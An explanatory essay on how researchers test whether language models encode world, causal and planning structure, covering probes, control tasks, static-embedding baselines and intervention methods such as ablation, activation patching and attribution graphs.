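# Do large language models encode causal and planning structure, and how can we tell?

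## What would it mean for a language model to encode causal or planning structure?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train them on enormous collections of text, after which they can write essays, repair computer code and answer questions about what would happen to a bridge that lost one of its supports. A model acquires whatever it uses to answer such questions while learning to predict text, and stores it in billions of numbers that are set by training, not by programmers. Researchers want to know whether these numbers reflect only regularities in the text or also the situations it describes, including what causes what and which steps must come before others.

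### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are sometimes whole words and sometimes fragments. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. If the unfinished sentence "The capital of Texas is" is split into five tokens, one per word, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each. At this stage, each vector depends only on the word and its place in the sentence.

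The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer does two things. Its attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "Texas" can pick up that the sentence concerns a capital, and the vector at "is" can pick up both facts. A small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites what was there. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe how each step reads from the vector and adds its result back in:

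vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feedforward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds to it stays until a later layer removes it. The value of the stream at one token position after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. A hidden state has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

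After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final token, "is", into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. "Austin" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write more text, the system picks a likely token, appends it and runs the network again. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that all the information the model uses to predict the next token must therefore reach that final hidden state.

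Training starts from random parameters, with predictions no better than chance. Over billions of steps, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. Developers usually add a second phase that makes the answers more useful to people, but most of a model's abilities come from the first.

Sceptics conclude that a language model has learned only which words tend to follow which, and nothing about the world those words describe. They say that researchers who report finding causes or plans inside the model are reading their own concepts into statistical prediction.

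### Relations, causes and plans

An abstract relation can hold between many different pairs of things. For example, Austin is the capital of Texas, and Paris is the capital of France. If a model represents this relation, its hidden states for the two pairs have something in common beyond what it stores about each city.

Causal structure is a matter of which things bring about which others. Consider three variables: air pressure, the reading on a barometer, and a storm. The causal graph is

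barometer reading ← air pressure → storm

A fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings a storm. The reading predicts the storm very well, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. We can work this out if we know the causal arrows, which run from pressure to the reading and from pressure to the storm, but not if we know only that low readings and storms go together.

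*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning as reasoning about which actions lead to a goal, and in which order. A language model's actions are tokens, so the goal is a later word or concept and the steps are the words before it. The paper requires an internal representation of the later word that causes the model to produce it (forward planning) and that also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). Suppose the prompt stops at "The capital of Texas" and the hidden state at "Texas" already represents Austin. Erasing that representation may well stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would show forward planning. Backward planning requires that the representation also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely, since a model can guess "is" without knowing the capital. Predicting a model's later tokens from its hidden states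 is even weaker evidence of planning, because a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable without planning at all.

We have now used "cause" in two senses. Air pressure causes storms in the world, and the Austin representation causes a word to appear inside the network. From here on, *causal structure* means cause-and-effect relations in the world, and *causal role* means the effect that a representation has on later computation and output. A representation can have a causal role without representing causal structure. For example, being the capital of a state is not a causal relation, but a representation of it can have a causal role in producing "Austin". Conversely, a researcher might be able to read from some hidden state that pressure drives storms, even though no later layer depends on that information. Experiments that alter hidden states test for causal role. Taken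 alone, they don't show that the model represents any causal structure, but the two are easy to confuse because researchers describe evidence for both as "causal evidence".

### Four claims

People who say that a model encodes some structure may mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. The structure is *decodable*: a simple function that researchers have trained can read it out of the hidden states.
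2. The model *uses* it: altering it inside the model changes the output in the predicted way.
3. It is *coherent* across situations: the model treats the same state of affairs alike however the text arrived at it, and keeps different ones apart.
4. It *carries over*: the model draws on it in a task for which nobody trained it.

A study of taxi routes shows the gaps between them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on journeys through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The taxi's location was decodable from the last layer, where a linear probe, the simplest kind of readout function, recovered the current intersection in 91 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model.

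The probe can't show whether the model uses the encoded intersection to pick the next turn. A hidden state has many dimensions, and the computation that picks the turn may use quite different ones from those the probe found. To find out, someone would have to alter the encoded intersection and see whether the model then proposed a turn that was legal at the new one.

Even if it did, the model could still lack a coherent map. Two routes that reach the same corner, with the same destination ahead, allow the same continuations, so a model with a coherent map of the city should treat them alike. The Manhattan models often didn't. The three models scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 on a measure of this where the true map scores 1, although nearly every next turn they proposed was legal. A rough estimate of the cab's location is usually enough to get the next turn right, and it requires much less than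 a map.

A model might also have a coherent map that it can use for only one purpose. Suppose a model gives flawless directions, and engineers then train it on a few examples to estimate the walking distance between two corners. If it can use its map, it should learn a lot from those few examples. But the new training might leave the map unchanged and produce an unrelated rule of thumb. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer that predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a law of gravity that looked nothing like Newton's. The example is imperfect because accurate orbits don't guarantee coherence in the sense of the third claim. The failure also isn't a fixed limit of transformers. Liu,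 Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, obtained Newtonian force representations after they gave the network continuous coordinates, added noise to its training contexts and limited how much of the earlier input it could use.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a similar list of requirements for an internal state of a language model to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use. They treat each requirement as a matter of degree, and the four claims here are matters of degree too. A model can use a structure only a little, or have one that is coherent for short journeys but not for long ones.

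### A formal definition of a world model

For the first two claims there is a more exact formulation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from a world W and an observation function α, which turns the world into input data X. The network is a function f from X to outputs Y. They cut it at an intermediate stage, such as the hidden states after some layer, and call the space of those states Z. The network is now two functions in sequence, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ runs from input to hidden states and f₂ from hidden states to output. The taxi fits the scheme like this:

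| Symbol | Meaning | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | Manhattan's streets and a cab moving through them |
| α | observation function | writing the journey down as compass directions |
| X | input | the directions so far |
| Z | internal space | hidden states after a chosen layer |
| Y | output | probabilities for the next direction |
| M | simplified picture of the world | the cab's current intersection |
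| φ₁ | map from W to M | finding the cab on a street plan |
| g | map from Z to M | the linear probe |

Z contains a world model M if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, simplifying the world directly gives the same result as observing it, running the first part of the network on the observation, and reading the hidden states with g. Real networks will satisfy this condition only approximately.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, because a complicated enough g could do all the computation itself. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. For g, "simple" usually means linear. For φ₁, it often has to mean "something a person can readily understand", which they admit is vague. They then add conditions to rule out uninteresting cases.

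A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function can compute M directly from the input. If Manhattan were a perfect grid of equal blocks, the cab's position would be its starting point plus the moves in each direction. That is a linear function of the input, so we would learn nothing about the network from finding the position in Z with a linear probe. Li and colleagues similarly point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so reading places from a language model's hidden states with a linear probe doesn't by itself show that the language model learned one.

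It is *emergent* if no simple function can get M from the output. A network whose task was to name the current intersection would more or less have to represent that intersection to produce its answer, so the representation would not be emergent.

It is *causal* if M accounts for some aspect A of the output. Formally, there are functions h from Y to A and φ₂ from M to A such that h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, and A must vary with the input. "Causal" here refers to M's role in producing the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network, described by Radford and colleagues in 2017, that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one. Sentiment accounts for the tone of the text, though it doesn't determine the next character.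 If M determines the entire output, the model is *causally complete*, which Li and colleagues expect only in small artificial tasks. Without some causal condition, Z could contain a good world model in one part while f₂ used only the other part.

Tic-tac-toe shows why accuracy isn't one of these conditions. A programmer could list every possible sequence of moves with the resulting board beside it. The program would never make a mistake, but it would be odd to credit it with a model of the game. It fails the conditions whichever part of it we take as Z. If Z is the list of moves as the program receives it, anything a simple function can read from Z it can also read from the input, so the model isn't learned. If Z is the stored answer, the board is already in the output, so the model isn't emergent. If Z is the row number in the table, g has to be a second lookup table that records which board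 goes with which row, because the number itself doesn't describe the board. Row numbers assigned at random would work just as well. Li and colleagues suggest a similar check for doubtful cases, which is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether an equally simple readout still works.

The definition requires less than the third and fourth claims do. It allows for *local* world models, which hold only for some range of situations, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have at most local ones. It also covers only states of the world, not the effects of actions on them, which they leave for later work. By contrast, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires a latent world model to have a state that evolves over time in a way that helps predict what comes next, and that reflects the consequences of an agent's actions.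 Representing a state and representing how it changes are separate achievements, since a state can contain the right variable and still advance it incorrectly, as Vakalis (2026) observes in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*.

The omission matters a great deal for causes and plans. A network could meet all of Li and colleagues' conditions for air pressure, barometer reading and storm, so that each current value could be decoded and affected the output, without anything in it corresponding to the arrows. To show that the network had the arrows, researchers would need evidence of how its states and answers change when someone in the story pushes the barometer's needle down.

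## What can be read out of hidden states, and when does a successful readout mislead?

Most evidence that a language model encodes some structure starts with a probe, a small readout function like the one that recovered the taxi's intersection from the Manhattan models. A probe tests only whether a structure can be decoded from the model's hidden states, and even this is easy to misjudge, because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

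### Building a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's hidden states contain the tense of a sentence. We label a few thousand sentences as past or present. We run each sentence through the model, keeping its parameters fixed, and save one hidden state, such as the one at the final full stop after layer 20. We fit a simple function on four fifths of the sentences to predict tense from the hidden state, and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth. Researchers usually repeat this at every layer to see where the property becomes readable.

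For a property with two values, the function is usually a linear classifier:

p(past) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. If a hidden state had only two entries, h = (2, −1), and the probe had w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability of past tense about 0.82. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimise

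−(1/N) Σ log p(correct label of sentence i) + α‖w‖²

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit quirks of the training sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this method on open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. With more than two classes, the probe has a row of weights for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

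To read out a number, such as a latitude, researchers use ridge regression. They stack the hidden states as the rows of a matrix A and the true values as the rows of a matrix Y, with one column for latitude and one for longitude. The weights are

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

With a single hidden dimension and a single target, this reduces to w = Σaᵢyᵢ / (Σaᵢ² + λ), so a larger λ pulls the weight towards zero. The usual score for the predictions on held-out items is

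R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A hidden state usually contains enough information to identify the current word. A flexible probe with plenty of training data could therefore learn a dictionary, in which "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article, and score well on grammar even if the model represented none. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition and "the" as a verb wherever they occurred, and trained a probe to predict the random tags. The model can't have learned these tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and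 memorising what goes with it. They call this a control task, and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried it on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, with 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe and hidden states | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Probe with one hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
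| Linear probe, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear probe, untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The two probes for layer 1 are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the larger one also scored 92.8 percent when words were assigned arbitrary tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real tags barely changed.

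The last row is more worrying because a network whose upper layers had random weights came within 0.3 points of the accuracy of ELMo's trained second layer. This is presumably because most words have one usual tag, so knowing the word is nearly enough to predict the tag. The difference in selectivity suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words, whereas accuracy alone would suggest that training those layers had achieved almost nothing.

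*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same tag in the control task, so the best possible strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that needs many parameters or many examples then gets a worse score.

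Control tasks also help little when no item appears in both the training and test sets. If a probe predicts the locations of cities and every test city is new to it, memorising random coordinates for the training cities won't help it on the control task, so any probe that beats chance on the real task will look selective. The concern in such cases is that the words in the names already carry the location information.

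### Information that the model never needed

Even a selective probe can recover information that the model doesn't use for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the judgement. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the accuracy was 82.9 percent.

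Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already reflected a large body of other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 percent, again with almost no difference between the two training sets. They then built an artificial task in which two strings of letters matched if they began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. It had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden dimensions retained less of this information, so apparently networks with spare capacity can retain information that is useless for their task.

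A large language model has some use for tense in almost any text, so nobody can set up quite the same guarantee for it. But the model may not use tense at the layer and position where a probe finds it.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, but that depends on the probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions from hidden states in its written reasoning. A linear probe was right 32 percent of the time. A probe that could combine many token positions was right 88 percent of the time. When trained on random labels, the second probe reached only 28 percent, so it wasn't simply memorising. The hidden states contained the information, but not in a form that a linear probe could read at each token.

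### A map of the world in Llama-2

In a prominent probing study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) reported evidence that language models learn something coherent that reflects the real world, rather than just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They used Meta's Llama-2 models and assembled six datasets. Three contained places, one each for the whole world, the United States and New York City. The others contained historical figures with their years of death, creative works with release dates, and news headlines with publication dates.

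They ran each name through the model, saved the hidden state at its last token after every layer, and fitted ridge regressions to predict coordinates or dates from these states. On a collection of 39,585 places worldwide, R² for held-out names was 0.88 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 with the 70-billion-parameter one. For year of death, it was 0.79 and 0.84. For places in New York City, most of which are obscure, it was only 0.22 and 0.36. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers, then levelled off. Nonlinear probes added at most 0.02 on the world places, and asking the model for the coordinates beforehand made almost no difference.

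Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. Llama-2 might have no coordinates at all, only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could then assemble a latitude as follows, where each bracket is 1 or 0:

latitude ≈ 46 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan) − 10 × (in Brazil) + …

The probe would place both Lille and Marseille at 46 degrees north, only a few degrees off in each case, and R² would be high. But the map would be in the probe's weights, learned from the researchers' labels, rather than in Llama-2.

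To test whether a language model represents coordinates or only which country a place is in, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then predicted the locations of places in that country. The error for each place was the share of all places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so lower is better and random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing from training. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into ours, but conceded that a hierarchy of membership features that cross national borders could produce the same pattern. They also found single neurons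 that track location or date, and described their findings overall as showing an ingredient of a causal world model rather than a complete one.

### The same map from word associations

Much of this result doesn't require Llama-2. Older methods give each word one fixed vector, called a static embedding, computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. "Bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", and no network processes the phrase as a whole. The approach goes back to linguists of the 1950s who held that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

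Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis for world places and historical figures with static embeddings in place of hidden states. Each name became the average of the vectors for its words. The split into training and test items and the type of regression stayed the same. GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText are three widely used sets of static embeddings, and the Llama-2 figures are those of Gurnee and Tegmark:

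| Representation | Place coordinates (R²) | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Why should word associations contain a map at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation. Suppose that the probability of finding two place names near each other in text depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

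P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

A method such as Word2Vec in effect compresses a table of these co-occurrences and keeps its strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the patterns are waves across the map. The longest waves vary slowly across it and work as rough coordinates, while shorter ones add detail. A linear probe can therefore recover location from a weighted sum of the waves. The same reasoning applies to historical years and predicts that the months form a circle. The circle remains even if one deletes every sentence that mentions two months together, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year.

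The superficial statistics of text contain a rough map of the world because geography affects what people write. This blurs the contrast between learning those statistics and learning a picture of the world, so evidence that Llama-2 has learned something more has to come from what it does better than the statistics alone would allow.

Barenholtz examined where that advantage comes from. Most countries are small compared with the world, so predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. Predicting when each person died from the century alone gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding. A higher R² on these datasets therefore mostly reflects better sorting of places into countries and people into centuries.

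To measure the finer ordering, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlated what was left. A representation that contained only country membership would score 0. For latitude, GloVe scored 0.06, the smaller open model Pythia-2.8B scored 0.20, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.35. For longitude, they scored 0.05, 0.12 and 0.23. Within centuries, no representation scored above 0.12.

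Another analysis in the paper shows that Llama-2-7B holds a fair amount of information about where places lie within their countries, and that static embeddings account for only part of it. A probe trained to minimize total error improves most by getting the country right, and may neglect anything finer. Barenholtz therefore removed from the hidden states everything that a linear function could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what these static embeddings could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39.

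The advantage also arises inside the network. Llama-2-7B's input vectors, averaged over all the tokens of a place's name, predicted latitude with an R² of 0.53 and longitude with an R² of 0.60, about the same as static embeddings. After layer 24, both R² values were 0.88. By the standard that Li and colleagues set for a learned world model, this gap is some evidence that Llama-2 has one.

Some of what the layers contribute may be working out which thing a name refers to. An average of word vectors can't distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the American state. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. On the places and people that have such a vector, the results were:

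| Representation | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error (km) | Year of death (R²) | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R² for coordinates, though their typical error is twice as large. For year of death, their R² is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's. The comparison favors the entity vectors because each one already represents the right place or person, which a language model has to infer from the name, and because they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that, once the referent is settled, fixed associations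 are enough for most of the probe's performance.

The probe failed on all the representations when it had to predict the coordinates of places on a continent left out of its training data. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2-7B, and −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe. When whole periods of history were left out, R² was 0.19 with Llama-2-7B and −0.11 with GloVe. The failure on continents is weaker evidence against a map than it looks, because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training range. The probe could fail even if the model stored every place as a point on a globe, since longitude isn't a linear function of position on a sphere.

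Barenholtz presents strong evidence that accurate decoding doesn't by itself show that a language model encodes more than word associations. The study doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. It tests no model larger than Llama-2-7B and doesn't examine individual neurons, the effects of changing hidden states, or behavioural evidence.

### Controls for a probing study

A shuffled-label control retrains the probe on randomly reordered labels to measure how well it can do by fitting noise. This control is often too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, notes that shuffling destroys the smoothness of any quantity that varies gradually across space, so a probe for any such quantity beats the control. A better shuffle preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026)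 trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would correct an answer when copied into another run. Early states did so more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The probes trained on real labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

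Input-only baselines show how much of a property one can recover without the model. The crudest baselines use word counts. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes for moral content to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. Static embeddings are a stronger baseline. They usually have fewer dimensions than hidden states, which puts them at a disadvantage, so Barenholtz also reduced Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions to 300. This lowered its R² by only about 0.02.

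A study still needs a static-embedding baseline even if it keeps telltale words out of the text. Barenholtz also tested stories whose prompt forbade the writer to name the main character's emotion. With twelve emotions to choose from, averaged static embeddings still gave the right one 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random guessing. A study that probes for causal relations could have the same problem even after deleting every "because". But static embeddings were almost useless for predicting a word's position or the total word count in *Beyond Decodability* (2026), with an R² of about 0.01 for each.

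Random splits test a probe on new items from familiar groups, so researchers should also hold out whole groups, such as countries, periods or types of object. Poor results on these groups may come from the probe's own failure to extrapolate, so researchers should compare the model with a baseline on the same groups.

The last control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. A simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive, because random layers scramble information about the input words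 without destroying it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in the modern model Qwen 3.5-4B and found that the score fell from 0.80 with trained weights to 0.61 with random weights, where chance is 0.5. It attributes the remaining above-chance score to similarities among the input vectors.

Researchers can also keep the trained input vectors and randomise only certain layers to see what those layers add. Twenty random versions can be enough, because if the trained model beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

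## How can one test whether a model uses what it encodes?

To test whether a model uses information that a probe has read from its hidden states, researchers change a hidden state during a run and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Anyone who has the model's parameters can overwrite any activation at any layer and repeat the run with everything else unchanged. These experiments are easy to run, and most of the disagreement is about what the results show.

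### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes part of the computation. Researchers may set the output of one component to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs, which usually disturbs later layers less. To remove a single direction v, of length 1, from a hidden state h, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Suppose a probe reads tense along a direction v, and we ablate v by removing it from the model's activations. If the model then gets its tenses wrong but otherwise writes normally, it was probably using v. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that backup components, which normally do nothing, can become active when another component is ablated. So a model may normally use v even if ablating it changes nothing.

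Steering adds something instead. The usual vector is the difference between two averages, such as the mean hidden state for past-tense sentences minus the mean for present-tense ones:

δ = μ(past) − μ(present)

ĥ = h + αδ

The number α sets the strength. If adding δ in the middle of a present-tense story makes the model continue in the past tense, the direction has a causal role. Adding any large enough vector will change the output somehow, so a careful study also adds random vectors of the same length for comparison.

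Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Makelov and colleagues explain it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We run that sentence and save one hidden state. We then run "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the corresponding hidden state with the saved one, and let the model finish. If it now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved state carried information about where the landmark is. A common score compares the patched run with the two ordinary ones:

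recovery = (patched − Colosseum run) / (Eiffel run − Colosseum run)

Each term is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If this difference is 4 in the Eiffel run, −4 in the Colosseum run and 2 after patching, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Recovery can exceed 1 or fall below 0, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, because a patch can overshoot or push the model the wrong way. The model computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state after the last layer alone, so patching that state always gives a recovery of 1. The informative results come from patching earlier layers and positions.

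Path patching narrows this down to one route. A component in layer 5 might affect a component in layer 9 directly, or through everything in between. Because the residual stream is a sum, the early component's output is a separate term in the later one's input, and researchers can exchange that term alone:

new input = old input − early output in this run + early output in the other run

They make the exchange only where the later component reads its input and keep the components in between at their original values. If the answer still changes, the direct route from the earlier component to the later one affects it.

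Each of these results is weak evidence on its own. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the evidence for a proposed mechanism is strong when patching it restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, replacing it with something simpler preserves the behaviour, and these effects carry over to new examples.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A successful patch shows that a hidden state matters, but leaves open what computation it belongs to. Causal abstraction is a way to test a hypothesis about the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. A natural algorithm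 has two intermediate variables:

left = (a equals b)

right = (c equals d)

answer = (left equals right)

The researcher first aligns these variables with parts of the network. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, one neuron computes a − b and another computes b − a, and both replace negative results with zero. Both neurons output zero exactly when a and b are equal, so together they can represent *left*.

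The next step is an interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is (star, star, moon, sun), so *left* is true, *right* is false, and the answer is no. In a second input, (cup, key, hat, hat), *left* is false. If we copy that value of *left* into the algorithm's run on the base input, *left* and *right* are both false and the answer becomes yes. We then run the network on the second input, copy the state of the two neurons, and insert it into the network's run on the base input. The network passes if its answer also changes to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps, across many pairs of inputs, after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

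Trained networks seldom keep a variable in neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this puzzle, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but that the match appeared once researchers rotated the space of hidden states, so that the new axes were mixtures of neurons. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. It rotates both hidden states with a matrix R, swaps the coordinates reserved for the variable, and rotates the result back:

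ĥ = R⁻¹ [ (I − D) R h(base) + D R h(source) ]

D is a matrix that keeps the reserved coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I leaves everything as it is. With one reserved coordinate, the formula amounts to replacing the base state's value along one direction v:

ĥ = h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) v

The search starts with an arbitrary R and adjusts it step by step to make the algorithm's answer more probable after each swap, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on inputs not used in the search. The method can find variables that nobody could locate by inspecting neurons. But because it optimises for any direction that produces the desired answer, it may find one that the network does not normally use.

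### Tracing the capital of Texas

Distributed alignment search requires researchers to propose an algorithm to test. Anthropic has developed a method that also suggests hypotheses. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's feedforward networks but has far more units, only a few of which are active at once. Their transcoder had 30 million of these units, called features. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, and researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

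Substituting the transcoder for the feedforward networks gives a replacement model. It doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt Lindsey and colleagues add the remaining differences back in as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, from the original model's run. They can then calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later feature and the final output, which gives an attribution graph. They delete the graph's weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand.

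One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. Simplified, it looks like this:

Dallas → Texas → say "Austin"

capital → say a capital → say "Austin"

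Dallas → say "Austin"

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for saying "Austin", but barely affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened those for saying a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals.

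The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

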